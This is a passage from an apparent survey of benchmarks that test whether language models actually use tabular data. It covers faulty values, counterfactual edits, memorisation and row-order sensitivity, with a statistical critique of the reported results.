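Many newer systems analyse a table by writing Python code, looking at the output and revising the code if necessary. *SleuthBench* (2026) tests six models in this way on tables with 1,000 rows, which have been edited to contain a particular pattern that the questions ask the model to find. The models could not have memorised a pattern that the researchers had just created, so a right answer is better evidence that they used the table. They can access the table only through code, because earlier work had found models unreliable even at looking up cells in a table in the prompt. The tests remain difficult for the models.

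Gu and colleagues changed values to test whether models notice faulty data. Their edits introduce missing values, placeholders such as 9999, implausible extremes, inconsistent units and contradictions between cells. Each edit affects at most 10% of the rows but makes a straightforward calculation give the wrong result. For one question, the model must calculate the average fare per mile of a set of taxi rides, and an edited row may list a fare of −1 dollar. The model should correct such a value if the rest of the table makes this possible and otherwise leave the row out.

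o4-mini, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2025, answered every question correctly on the clean tables when it used code, but its score fell to about 41% on the edited ones. This test requires the opposite response from FREB-TQA, where a model should accept that Olsson received 361 votes. A program that uses every value exactly as given will therefore pass FREB-TQA and fail this test. Its wrong answer would show that it took the table too literally, not that it answered without using the table.

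Zhang and colleagues tested whether models have trouble finding the faulty values or dealing with them. They took 154 of these tables and had people identify the errors that affected the answer and decide how to repair them. Qwen Plus, MiniMax-M2.5 and GPT-5 Mini then answered questions about the faulty table, a version with the errors marked, and a version with the errors repaired. For the marked tables, the researchers instructed the models to correct a marked value if the table supported a reliable replacement, and otherwise to exclude its row.

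Marking the errors changed accuracy only slightly, and the changes were not statistically reliable. When the models could write code, they scored between 39.0 and 59.1 percentage points higher on the repaired tables than on the marked ones. Even with the wrong values marked, the models often answered incorrectly. The markers may have caused some of the wrong answers, because a program treats a number with text around it as text. But the size of the gap suggests that many came from mistakes in deciding how to repair a value or whether to leave out a row.

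## Tables that contradict known facts

A model probably hasn't memorized how many votes Olsson received, so changing that number only tests whether it reads the new one. Changing a well-known fact is a harder test, because the edited table then contradicts the model's training text, and a model that relies on memory will give the old answer.

A model can also give the old answer for other reasons. In the earlier example, changing the release date of *Breakfast in America* from March to December 1979 makes the claim that the album came out at the end of 1979 true. A model that remembers the real date will still label the claim contradicted. A model that relies on the wording will do the same if claims phrased like this one were usually false in its training data, and a model that misreads the date might too.

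### Swapped and hand-edited infoboxes

Gupta and colleagues made tables that contradict known facts from InfoTabS, using only claims that the original table entails or contradicts. They left out neutral claims because most of these concern information outside the table, and editing the tables for them would have meant inventing new rows.

Some of the edits swap a value between two tables that share a key. For example, the album *Breakfast in America* lasts 46:06 and the film *Bridesmaids* lasts 125 minutes, so after the swap the edited table lists the album at 125 minutes. The claim about the film's length, "Bridesmaids has a running time of over 3 hrs", becomes a claim about *Breakfast in America*, and the table still contradicts it. Other edits swap the titles of two tables and change the subject of the claims to match. Both kinds of swap preserve the labels. To flip the labels, three annotators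 edited tables by hand, producing 942 pairs from the standard test set and 885 from the training set.

The next table shows the label a model would give if it relied on the edited table, its memory or the claim's wording. The last column assumes that the wording suggests the original label, as it did for about 61% of the claims that the claim-only model judged.

| Edit | Claim | From the edited table | From memory | From wording |
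|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lengths swapped | *Breakfast in America* has a running time of over 3 hours | contradicted | contradicted | contradicted |
| Titles swapped | *Bridesmaids* is a pop album with a length of 46 minutes | entailed | contradicted | entailed |
| Release date changed by hand | *Breakfast in America* was released at the end of 1979 | entailed | contradicted | contradicted |

In the first example, the table and memory give the same answer, since the real album doesn't last three hours either. A false claim usually stays false in the real world when its subject is swapped, so the swaps test memory mainly on entailed claims. Flipping the label makes the table conflict with both memory and wording.

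The results are as follows (accuracy in %). The full model is RoBERTa-large with both the table and the claim.

| Model and data | Original tables | Label preserved | Label flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model, standard test set | 71.99 | 69.65 | 44.01 |
| Claim-only model, standard test set | 60.89 | 58.19 | 27.68 |
| Full model, training set | 94.38 | 78.53 | 48.70 |
| Claim-only model, training set | 99.94 | 82.23 | 0.06 |

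If the full model often relied on memory over the table, the swaps should have made it get many more entailed claims wrong. Its score on the standard test set fell by only 2.34 points. If half the claims were entailed and the whole drop came from them, its score on entailed claims would have fallen by less than 5 points. The claim-only model, which sees no table, lost 2.70 points, so the new subjects in the claims may explain both drops. However, the wording of the claims still helped predict the right label in this test, which may have hidden some effect of memory.

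The larger drops in performance on the training set are poor evidence about facts from Wikipedia. The claim-only model had memorized the labels of almost all the training claims, so it misclassified almost all of these claims once the annotators reversed the labels.

### Memory and wording in the flipped pairs

Flipping the labels lowered the full model's score on the standard test set by 28 points. To find out why, Gupta and colleagues looked at the pairs where the model was right on one version of the table and wrong on the other. They divided these pairs by whether the claim-only model had given the right label for the original table. The figures are percentages of all pairs.

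| Full model's predictions | Claim-only model right | Claim-only model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Right on the original, wrong on the edited table | 33.12 | 11.79 |
| Wrong on the original, right on the edited table | 6.48 | 11.43 |
| Net loss | 26.64 | 0.36 |

Gupta and colleagues present these figures while discussing the flipped labels. The figures do cover those edits, since they add up to a net loss of 27.00 points, close to the 27.98-point fall for flipped labels and far from the 2.34-point fall for preserved ones.

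They attribute the 11.79% to memory, because the claim-only model had not found the right label for these claims from their wording. But almost as many pairs, 11.43%, changed in the opposite direction, which memory of the real facts can't explain. The difference is three or four of the 942 pairs.

The evidence that the model relies on wording is much better. Where the claim-only model was right, the full model went from right to wrong on 54% of the pairs and from wrong to right on 11%. Where the claim-only model was wrong, those rates were 30% and 29%. So the full model was more likely to fail on the edited table when the wording favored the original label. Gupta and colleagues think memory also caused errors in these pairs, but reliance on wording alone would produce the same errors.

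The near tie in the other pairs doesn't rule out memory, because wording and memory favour opposite labels there. If the wording suggested the wrong label for the original, that label usually became correct after the flip, so a model that followed the wording would go from wrong to right. Something else must have pushed the full model about as strongly towards the original's correct label. The model may have memorised the facts, learned wording patterns that the claim-only model didn't, or found support for the original label in a row that the annotators left unchanged.

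Some of the new labels may also have been wrong. When the annotators checked one another's work on the standard test set, they put its accuracy at 86.57%. If the errors stayed in the data and were spread evenly, about 5% of all pairs would have both a wrong new label and a wrong answer from the claim-only model. A full model that read those tables correctly would be counted as failing, which could explain nearly half of the 11.79%. Memory may therefore have caused some of the errors, but these figures don't show that it did.

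The full model did follow some of the edits. It was right on 71.99% of the original tables, and 44.91% of all pairs went from right to wrong. It was therefore right both times on about 27% of all pairs, a little over a third of those it originally got right. On these pairs, it must have switched between entailed and contradicted when the table changed.

### A false value in place of the answer

Bhandari and colleagues ran a similar test in table question answering. They used WikiTableQuestions tables that have the answer in a cell, and replaced that answer with a false one. In a table of an athlete's competitions, for example, "Bangkok, Thailand" becomes "Beijing". They had ChatGPT-3.5 supply the false answers, instructing it to give one word of the same type as the original. In a second version, they always used the meaningless string "r@nD0m v@1u3" as the replacement. A model is right if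 it returns whatever the cell now contains.

| Exact match | Larger models | Smaller models |
|---|---|---|
| Original table | 0.36 | 0.25 |
| Plausible false value | 0.21 | 0.14 |
| Meaningless string | 0.14 | 0.10 |

Something besides memory must lower the scores, because models score 7 points lower when the cell contains a meaningless string than when it contains "Beijing". Memory could explain the fall from 0.36 to 0.21 if models answer "Bangkok" although the table contains "Beijing", but they should remember Bangkok just as strongly when the cell contains the string. If memory were the only cause, the two scores should be about equal, or the score with the string should be higher because nobody could confuse it with a real venue.

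A model may treat "r@nD0m v@1u3" as damaged data and look for another answer, which would be sensible, since the string is not a venue. It may also find the right cell but miscopy one of the odd characters, which exact match counts as wrong. Neither problem arises with "Beijing", so the test with the string can't measure how much of the loss from plausible values is due to memory. It does show that a model can fail to return an edited value without preferring a remembered one.

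When the answer was missing from the table, the larger models gave it for only 7% of the questions. Recall of the answer could therefore explain perhaps half of the 15-point fall, or more if seeing the false value makes the model more likely to recall the true one.

The loss of right answers was larger than 15 points, because questions that went from wrong to right offset part of it. For plausible values, the variation percentage was 40% and the exact match difference was −14 points. By the formula given earlier, about 27% of the questions went from right to wrong and 13% from wrong to right. The gains may partly reflect that a one-word answer like "Beijing" is easier to match exactly than "Bangkok, Thailand".

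The expected answer may also be wrong for some edited tables. Suppose a question asks for the highest score in a column, which is 42, and the edit changes it to 30. The correct answer is now the next-highest score, but the expected answer would still be 30. The number of such cases matters a lot because only 141 questions received these edits.

### ContraTable

Using two edited databases of the same design could avoid many of these problems. Wang and Liu did this in June 2026 with ContraTable. They started from files on the football transfer market, which cover more than 37,000 players, 400 clubs and 99,000 transfers, and focused on transfers from 2023 to 2025. One database keeps the real facts, while the other has the same tables, identifiers and links between tables but different facts about countries, clubs and players, such as capitals, stadiums, citizenship, height and preferred foot.

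The false values are plausible. A program swaps capitals among countries so that no country keeps its own, changes related fields together, such as a country's name and code, and shifts numbers and dates by small amounts. It leaves records of transfers and games unchanged. A program also computes the correct answer from each database, so nobody has to guess how an edit affects the label.

There are 214 matched questions at three levels:

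- Level 1 has 61 questions that need one row of one table, such as a player's height.
- Level 2 has 79 questions that need a link between tables, such as going from a player to a club and then to the club's country.
- Level 3 has 74 questions for which the model must first work out which rows matter, for example by finding a player's latest transfer before a given date.

The program fills in the names separately for each database, so the two questions in a pair have the same wording and steps but may sometimes be about different players. Each prompt contains all the rows needed for the answer and some irrelevant ones. The model gives an answer with a short explanation, and GPT-4o judges them together, so a correct "yes" can count as wrong if the explanation conflicts with the table.

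GPT-5.4-Mini has a counterfactual gap of 0 points at level 1, 10.13 at level 2 and 18.92 at level 3. Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite scores 95.79% on the original database and 92.06% on the edited one. The table gives the results of the six strongest models as numbers of questions. A negative number means the model did better on the edited database.

| Model | Fewer right, level 1 (of 61) | Fewer right, level 2 (of 79) | Fewer right, level 3 (of 74) | Right in all, original / edited (of 214) |
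|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | −1 | 5 | 4 | 205 / 197 |
| GPT-5.4-Mini | 0 | 8 | 14 | 193 / 171 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 1 | 16 | 8 | 180 / 155 |
| Gemma-4-E4B-it | −1 | 16 | 11 | 176 / 150 |
| Gemma-4-E2B-it | 3 | 25 | 9 | 149 / 112 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 12 | 34 | 7 | 146 / 93 |

GPT-5.4-Mini answered all 61 level 1 questions correctly on both databases. When the answer was in a single cell, it read a false value correctly even if it had learned the real one. Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite made one error at this level, on the original database, which Wang and Liu attribute to an ambiguous question.

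Some of the gaps are small enough to be due to chance. Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite got eight fewer questions right, but we don't know how many answers changed in each direction. If nine went from right to wrong and one from wrong to right, chance would produce a split at least that uneven about 2% of the time. If 17 went from right to wrong and all nine of its original errors became right, the figure would be 17%. GPT-5.4-Mini got 22 fewer questions right, which would be unlikely by chance even if all 21 of its original errors had become right answers.

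Wang and Liu conclude that models rely more on memory as the reasoning gets harder. Only GPT-5.4-Mini fits this pattern well. For the other five models in the table, the gap is largest at level 2. Wang and Liu point out that weak models have less to lose at level 3 because they already do badly there. But Qwen3.5-9B got 49 of the 74 level 3 questions right on the original database and lost a net 8 of them, while at level 2 it lost 16 of 71, a larger share of what it could lose.

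Wang and Liu did not ask the questions without the tables, so we don't know which facts the models could give without them. They also did not count how often a wrong answer on the edited database matched the original fact. They plan to do both. They read the explanations for answers that changed and report that these often cited real-world knowledge, but they give no counts, and such explanations may not show how the model reached its answer.

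Without those controls, a gap can have causes other than the model repeating a remembered answer. Memory may help with the original questions without affecting answers to the edited ones. A model that knows which country a club plays in can answer a level 2 question without following the link between the tables. On the edited database, it has to follow the link and may lack the skill to do so. The gap would then mean that the original score was too high, whereas Wang and Liu take it to mean that remembered facts caused the model to answer incorrectly.

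### When wrong answers do not repeat the original fact

Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) made the second of these checks in *MemoReason*, but on text instead of tables. They took the introductions of 100 Wikipedia articles, wrote 12 questions about each, and produced ten versions of every article with invented people, places, numbers and dates. Rules kept the new versions coherent. For example, if an article reports 14 casualties, with 9 injured and 5 dead, the invented numbers must also add up.

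All nine models did worse on the invented versions. On reasoning questions whose answers changed with the text, accuracy fell by 6.5 to 8.1 points. Across all questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most accurate model, scored 95.67% on the real articles and 92.30% on the invented ones. But the wrong answers seldom repeated the original fact, and Tighidet and colleagues report a rate of 1.0% to 3.2% for reasoning questions.

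That rate is lower than the share of wrong answers that repeat the fact. It appears to be an average over all questions, counting any question the model never got wrong as zero. Tighidet and colleagues describe this averaging for one of their additional tests, and the main figures are consistent with it. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave 41 wrong answers to simple lookup questions, and even a single match among them would be 2.4%, which is higher than the reported rate of 1.0%.

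We can still work out an upper limit. There were 300 reasoning questions of this type, so Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate of 2.0% is six questions on which every wrong answer repeated the original fact. Each question has ten versions, so these six account for at most about 60 of the model's 325 wrong answers, or 19%. The limit is lower for the other eight models. Most of the errors therefore took another form, although the published rate may understate direct recall.

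Invented names might keep a model from recalling the real facts. To check this, the researchers tested four models with the real names kept and only the numbers and dates changed, a setup closer to ContraTable's. The rates hardly changed, at 1.95% to 3.22%. The same calculation gives a limit of about 28% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

They also replaced only some of the names and values, mixing real and invented facts. Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell to 91.88% when 80% of them were replaced, and recovered slightly to 92.30% when all of them were. Nearly all of the loss therefore remained in articles about invented subjects, where little conflicted with what the model remembered. The model seems to reason a little better about subjects it knows than about new ones.

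ContraTable's gaps may have a similar cause, but the two tests are hard to compare. A level 2 question depends on several links, and a model could remember one fact and read the next from the table. For example, an edited database might move Arsenal to Spain and list Oslo as the capital of Spain and Rome as the capital of England. According to the database, the capital of the country where Arsenal plays is Oslo, but a model that remembers that Arsenal plays in England and then reads England's capital from the table would answer Rome.

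| Where the model gets the club's country | Where it gets the capital | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Table (Spain) | Table | Oslo |
| Memory (England) | Table | Rome |
| Table (Spain) | Memory | Madrid |
| Memory (England) | Memory | London |

Only Oslo is correct, and only London matches the original answer. A check for London alone would miss Rome and Madrid, although memory caused both. The program that computes the correct answers in ContraTable could also compute the answer for each mixture of old and new facts.

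A model can also rely too much on its prompt. *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning* (2025) tested two-step questions in which the prompt changes one fact. Some models ignored the change, while others relied only on the prompt when they also needed facts from memory. Claim checking similarly requires a model to balance the table against general knowledge.

### Checking what a model remembers

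To separate memory from other causes, an experimenter first has to find out what the model has memorised. Bordt, Nori and colleagues (2024) tested this for tables in *Elephants Never Forget*. They showed a model the first rows of a dataset, or several consecutive rows from the middle, and asked for the next row word for word. In other tests, they asked for only the start of the next row, or for one highly distinctive value, such as a passenger's name. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 could reproduce the first rows of all six popular datasets tested, and there was evidence that they had memorised rows throughout four of them, including a passenger list from the *Titanic*.

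Memorisation also raised the models' scores. Bordt and colleagues gave models 20 examples and asked them to predict one column from the others, such as whether a passenger survived. They changed digits that shouldn't affect the prediction and disguised names and identifiers. GPT-4's accuracy on the *Titanic* data fell from 96% to 82%. On a credit dataset that showed no sign of memorisation, it was 67% before and after the changes. These changes and other reformatting lowered accuracy on the memorised datasets by 6 points on average, but had no significant effect on the new datasets.

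ContraTable does not compare the effect of its edits on familiar and unfamiliar tables. If an edit makes a table harder to read, accuracy should fall on both. A loss that occurs only on familiar tables is much better evidence that the model relies on memory.

A model that fails to reproduce a table may still have learned something about it. *When Large Language Models Know the Table* uses five-option multiple-choice questions in which a model fills in hidden cells or picks the real row from among altered ones. On Adult, a set of census records, none of six models reproduced any of 250 rows. Yet the multiple-choice tests found prior knowledge of Adult in all six models in the final results, five of which had also taken the reproduction test. The multiple-choice tests found prior knowledge of four of the eight public datasets, but not of a synthetic one.

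The criterion is loose, since a model only has to do significantly better than random guessing. On the *Titanic* data, models kept part of their advantage when the researchers shuffled each column separately, so some of it came from knowing which values are common. The study doesn't measure how much this knowledge raises scores on other tasks. *The Illusion of Generalization in Tabular Language Models* (2026) examined five papers on models for tabular data and found that all of them relied on public datasets and none had checked for contamination.

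For question answering, it is more useful to know whether the model remembers the particular fact. An experimenter can ask the model for each original fact without showing it the table, then compare how the edit changes its answers about facts it knew and facts it didn't. The expected results depend on what causes the errors.

| Cause of the errors | Accuracy after editing known facts | Accuracy after editing unknown facts | Typical wrong answer |
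|---|---|---|---|
| The model recalls the answer | falls | stays the same | the original answer |
| The model recalls a fact it needs along the way | falls | stays the same | a mixture of old and new facts |
| The model loses the benefit of a familiar subject | falls | falls little or not at all | no fixed pattern |
| The edited values are harder to read or calculate with | falls | falls about as much | no fixed pattern |

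The experimenter also needs to know how often a wrong answer would match the original by chance. ContraTable changes, among other facts, a player's preferred foot. If the edit turns "left" into "right", a model that misreads the row will probably answer "left", which is also the real fact. Likewise, if an edit reverses the answer to a yes-or-no question, every wrong answer matches the original. Asking the same questions about obscure players would show how often such matches occur when the model has nothing to remember.

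## Changing the order of the rows

Reordering the rows of a table should not change any answers, except to the few questions about row order. This edit tests whether a model depends on where the rows are, but gives little evidence about whether it uses their contents.

A model that uses every relevant row can still fail this test, although a model that ignores the table passes, as noted earlier. For example, a model that works through the rows in sequence to find who received the fewest votes has to keep track of the lowest count so far, and it may lose track in one order but not in another. If a model always gives the same output for the same input, a changed answer is even evidence that the table affects its answers, since a claim-only model would never change its answer.

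### Reordered infoboxes

Gupta and colleagues reordered the rows of the InfoTabS tables and compared RoBERTa-large's labels before and after. Any change of label after reordering is invalid, as it is after deleting an irrelevant row. The table shows the rate of invalid changes (in %) for both edits.

| Label before the edit | Rows reordered | Irrelevant row deleted |
|---|---|---|
| Entailed | 12.02 | 6.1 |
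| Neutral | 8.79 | 4.2 |
| Contradicted | 11.36 | 6.0 |

When the rows were reordered, the model kept its label about nine times in ten. But it changed about twice as many labels as when a row was deleted, even though reordering removes nothing. Deleting a row moves the rows below it up by one place, while reordering can move every row. Changes in position, rather than the content of the deleted row, could therefore explain most of the labels that changed after an irrelevant row was deleted.

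These rates don't show whether the model is more likely to use rows in particular positions. Infoboxes usually list their keys in a customary order, and the model may do worse on a shuffled one just because it differs from the training data. An experimenter has to move a particular row to a chosen place to test whether its position matters.

### Moving the row with the answer

The first tests of this kind in table question answering shuffled all the rows. *RobuT* (Zhao and colleagues, 2023) shuffled rows as one of its edits to tables and questions, and found that systems got worse. Zhou and colleagues repeated that test on their lookup questions and found similar results for almost all of the six systems. The general-purpose models, GPT-3.5 and LLaMA 2, lost the most accuracy, and TAPEX and OmniTab lost the least.

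They then moved only the row with the answer, to a random place in the top, middle or bottom third of the table. They used only tables short enough for TaPas, which accepts 512 tokens, so that the row was not cut off for any system. This left 91% of the lookup questions.

The further down Zhou and colleagues moved the row with the answer, the more accuracy fell. Some systems did better with the row in the top part of the table than in its original place. Every version moves the same row, so the difference in accuracy between top and bottom must come from where the row ends up. They infer that such systems will often fail on long tables, where the answer can be far from the top. That seems likely, but their tables for these questions average only about 12 rows, so the test doesn't show how large the effect would be on long ones.

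### Sorted tables

Because most of the tables in these datasets are sorted, a model can sometimes copy from the last row instead of comparing values. To test for this shortcut, Zhou and colleagues moved the relevant rows of the WikiTableQuestions tables to random positions. They calculated the variation percentage separately for questions with words such as "highest" or "least" and for all other reasoning questions. The other questions serve as a control, because sorting helps less with them.

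| System | Other questions (%) | Comparison questions (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TaPas | 4.04 | 10.98 | 6.94 |
| LLaMA 2 | 12.89 | 17.11 | 4.22 |
| OmniTab | 6.02 | 7.37 | 1.35 |
| TAPEX | 9.70 | 10.24 | 0.54 |
| Binder | 9.07 | 9.47 | 0.40 |
| GPT-3.5 | 16.40 | 16.62 | 0.22 |

Zhou and colleagues conclude that all six systems use shortcuts of this kind, since every gap is above zero. Most of the gaps are too small to support this. If the 1,562 questions divide about evenly between the two groups, chance alone would often produce a gap of one or two points. The gap for TaPas is clearly larger than that, and the gap for LLaMA 2 probably is.

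GPT-3.5 changed more answers than TaPas in both groups of questions, but the gap between the groups is almost zero, so the sorted-table shortcut can't be the main cause of its unstable answers. TaPas did well when cell values were removed or changed, so it may use the values for many questions and the position for some.

The gap for TaPas could arise even if the model really compares the vote counts, because numbers are easier to compare when they are in order, for people as well as for models. Its wrong answers would help to show whether it does compare them. If a shuffle puts Leslie in the last row and the model now names Leslie as the candidate with the fewest votes, and does the same with whoever else comes last, it is copying from the last row.

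### Random orders and the worst order

A single shuffle tests one order out of a very large number. Dong and colleagues distinguish the average score over all permitted orders from the score in the worst one. They write a permitted reordering of a table T as

T′ = P_r T P_c

Here P_r rearranges the rows and P_c the columns. Each is a permutation matrix, a grid of zeros and ones with exactly one 1 in every row and column. The top left entry of P_r must be 1 so that the header stays at the top. A table with n data rows and m columns has n! × m! permitted orders, or about 1.6 billion for eight data rows and eight columns.

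Nobody can try them all, so the researchers search for a bad order with a method they call Adversarial Table Permutation. It uses gradients, which show how a small change in the input would affect the model's output. The difficulty is that an order can't change slightly, because a row is either in third place or it isn't. The method gets round this by letting a row be partly in several places at once:

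1. It replaces each permutation matrix with a "soft" one, whose entries lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1 in every row and column. A row of the table might then be 70% in second place and 30% in fifth.
2. It gives the model a matching blend of the rows' embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words inside the model. Position numbers can't be blended, so these follow the nearest real permutation.
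3. It adjusts the soft matrices to make the correct answer less probable. A penalty pushes their entries towards 0 and 1.
4. After 20 rounds, it takes the nearest real permutation and tests the model on the resulting table.

This takes about ten seconds per question on one graphics processor, but it requires access to the model's internals. The researchers therefore tested Gemini 2.5 and GPT-4o with an evolutionary search, which tries out orders and recombines the most damaging ones. The following table gives the scores on WikiTableQuestions, from 0 to 1, as rated by Gemini 2.5.

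| Model | Original | Random rows and columns | Rows reversed | Worst found, rows only | Worst found, rows and columns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.26 | 0.17 | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.46 | 0.31 | 0.41 | 0.35 | 0.22 |
| TableLLM-8B | 0.33 | 0.23 | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.14 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.26 | 0.19 | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
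| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.28 | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.12 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.42 | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| CodeLlama-7B | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.09 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.24 | 0.15 | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.09 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 0.88 | 0.68 | 0.81 | not tested | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o | 0.95 | 0.78 | 0.91 | not tested | 0.63 |

Much of the drop in performance comes from reordering the columns. For most of the models, reversing only the rows lowers performance far less than shuffling rows and columns together, and reversing the columns usually lowers it more than reversing the rows. Zhou and colleagues also found that models were more sensitive to column order. Dong and colleagues suggest that this is because, when a table is converted to text row by row, moving a row keeps the order of the words inside it, while moving a column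 changes the order in every row. Their study has no figures for shuffling the rows alone, so the "random" column in the table overstates the effect of doing so.

Row reversal is also a fairly direct test of the sorted-table shortcut. It moves the last row of a sorted table to the top, so a model that copied from the last row would name the candidate with the most votes instead of the fewest. When the rows were reversed, GPT-4o lost 4 points on WikiTableQuestions, 1 point on TAT-QA and 2 points on FetaQA. On WikiTableQuestions, gains on other questions could have offset at most 5 points of losses, so the loss before those gains was at most about 9 points. GPT-4o therefore can't have depended on the shortcut for many of its answers.

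Dong and colleagues analyse only one example in detail, and it shows how hard these failures are to interpret. The question is which sports competition had the largest average match attendance, and the answer is the State of Origin series, with 62,202. On the reordered table, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct copied out the rows with garbled numbers and gave "62" as the maximum. The researchers found that the model's attention to the correct competition's name, meaning the weight it gives to that part of the input, fell by more than a factor of four. They infer that the new order led the model to the wrong evidence. But 62 looks like the beginning of 62,202, so the model probably found the right row and then failed to report it properly.

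### Why the worst order doesn't give the usual error rate

A worst-case score shows that a harmful row order exists but doesn't measure how common such orders are. If one order in a thousand led to a wrong answer for each question, the worst-case score would be zero, even though a random order would cause a mistake only 0.1% of the time. The search also uses the correct answer to decide how to move the rows, which no ordinary process of compiling a table would do. Dong and colleagues describe their method as a diagnosis of the worst case. That case matters in practice if someone who wants a wrong answer can choose the order.

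People normally arrange tables in some sensible way, so random orders are not quite typical either. Testing a few common sort orders would give a better estimate of the error rate on tables that users have sorted by date or size.

Another result suggests that harmful orders are common for a minority of questions. For each question, the researchers tried 20 random orders of rows and columns and kept the most damaging one. GPT-4o scored 0.65 on WikiTableQuestions by this measure, compared with 0.78 for a single random order. If we treat the scores as shares of right answers, GPT-4o answered about 65% of the questions correctly in all 20 orders, so all its mistakes must come from the other 35%. Since 22% of its answers were wrong in a random order, it must have got these questions wrong in more than 60% of orders on average.

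### Moving rows that contain errors

Zhang and colleagues studied the effect of position with a different task. They gave models tables with faulty values and asked which rows contained errors that could affect the answer to a question. A model succeeded if it named every such row, even if it also named others. They did not ask models to answer the question in this experiment.

The tests used 60 tables. In one test, the faulty rows stayed together and the block moved from the front of the table to the back in five steps. In another, the faulty rows were spread out while their average position stayed the same. The accompanying table gives the success rates (in %).

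| Model and method | Block at the front | Block at the back | Rows together | Rows spread out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen Plus, reading | 61.1 | 72.8 | 72.3 | 56.1 |
| MiniMax-M2.5, reading | 47.8 | 59.4 | 59.3 | 49.7 |
| GPT-5 Mini, reading | 43.9 | 60.6 | 54.2 | 46.3 |
| Qwen Plus, with code | 66.1 | 73.3 | 72.1 | 69.9 |
| MiniMax-M2.5, with code | 38.3 | 43.3 | 44.4 | 40.7 |
| GPT-5 Mini, with code | 68.9 | 72.2 | 70.2 | 68.2 |

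Models given only the text scored 12 to 17 points higher when the faulty rows were at the end of the table. Zhou and colleagues found the opposite for rows containing the answer. The two studies used different models and tasks, and may also have laid out the prompt differently. In the test with faulty rows, the question came before the table, so the last rows were closest to where the model began to write. Nobody has tested whether this explains the reversal, but it would be easy to put the question after the table and check whether models then do better with the faulty rows at the front.

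All the differences were smaller when the models could also run code, and all could be due to chance. A program that checks a column for missing values treats the first and last rows alike.

All-or-nothing scoring makes Qwen Plus look more sensitive to the spacing between faulty rows. When the rows were spread out, its success rate fell by 16 points, but the average share of faulty rows it found fell by only about 5, from 81.8% to 77.0%. The model tends to find all or none of the rows when they are together, but more often misses just one when they are far apart, which counts as a complete failure. This scoring is reasonable for a calculation that a single wrong value can spoil.

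The researchers repeated both tests on 41 WikiSQL tables after removing three relevant values from each. When the gaps were spread out instead of close together, Qwen-Turbo's success rate fell from 80.5% to 48.0% and Qwen3-8B's from 64.2% to 35.0%. Position had a less regular effect. Qwen3-8B did slightly better at the back of the table than at the front, but worst in the middle.

### Position bias in newer models

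Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, tested eight models, from the small Qwen3-1.7B to GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4, on tasks without tables. In one task, the models answered multiple-choice questions with the correct option always at A, then always at B, and so on. In another, they answered questions using 20 documents, and the relevant document was placed at five different positions across tests. The researchers report the gap in performance between the best and worst positions.

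When the models answered the English multiple-choice questions directly, the gap was 15.3 points for Qwen3-1.7B, 8.1 for DeepSeek-V4 and 3.6 for GPT-5.2. Asking them to think step by step reduced the gap to 5.1 points for Qwen3-1.7B and 1.5 for DeepSeek-V4, but GPT-5.2's stayed at 3.6. Large models were not always steady, though, as GPT-5.2 had a gap of 20.8 points in Chinese with the same step-by-step prompt.

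The task with documents is closer to reading a table. The English gaps ranged from 6.8 points for Qwen3-1.7B to 2.1 for GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V3.2, and most models did best when the relevant document was at the beginning or the end. Li and colleagues also conclude that models that reason at length before answering are nearly immune to position bias. They base this on two DeepSeek models, one of which had little bias on the multiple-choice questions to begin with.

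Large reasoning models may therefore depend less on row order than the models in most of the table tests. How much less is uncertain, because the rows of a table are far more alike than 20 unrelated documents. GPT-5 Mini's 17-point difference in the test with faulty rows shows that position can still matter a good deal in tables, at least for smaller models.

The smallest gaps may not reflect position. The difference between the best and worst of five scores can't be negative, so random variation pushes it above zero. Each score for the documents comes from 500 questions. If a model's answers to 15% of them were coin flips, the best and worst of five runs with the relevant document in the same place would differ by about 2 points.

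### Repeated runs on the unchanged table

To find out how much of a difference in answers is due to row order, an experimenter has to know how much the answers vary when the order stays the same. Most chat models choose their words partly at random, and even with this randomness turned off, models that run on a company's servers don't always give exactly the same answer to the same prompt.

Suppose a model answers a question correctly with probability p. In two runs on the same table, it will be right once and wrong once with probability 2p(1 − p). For p = 0.9 this is 18%, so the variation percentage would be 18% even if the table weren't edited. GPT-3.5's figures of about 16.5% in the sorted-table test could arise without any effect from row order if a third of its answers were coin flips. Zhou and colleagues repeated the shuffles five times with different random orders, but that doesn't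 separate the effect of the order from the model's own variation. A fine-tuned system such as TaPas normally gives the same output for the same input, so its 10.98% doesn't have this problem.

If reordering the rows changes the probability of a right answer from p to p′, the probability that one run is right and the other wrong is p(1 − p′) + p′(1 − p) for one run on each version. For two runs on the same version, it averages p(1 − p) + p′(1 − p′) across the two versions, which is lower by (p − p′)². For example, if p is 0.9 and p′ is 0.7, runs on different versions differ 34% of the time and runs on the same version 30% of the time, so most of the observed variation is ordinary randomness. Subtracting only the 18% for the unchanged table would leave 16 points instead of 4, because the answers on the reordered table are more random. It is therefore best to repeat the runs on both versions.

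The baseline matters even more for worst-case tests. If a model has a 95% chance of answering each question correctly, it will get about 64% of the questions wrong at least once in 20 runs on an unchanged table. The worst of 20 orders should therefore be compared with the worst of 20 runs on the original table, which Dong and colleagues don't report.

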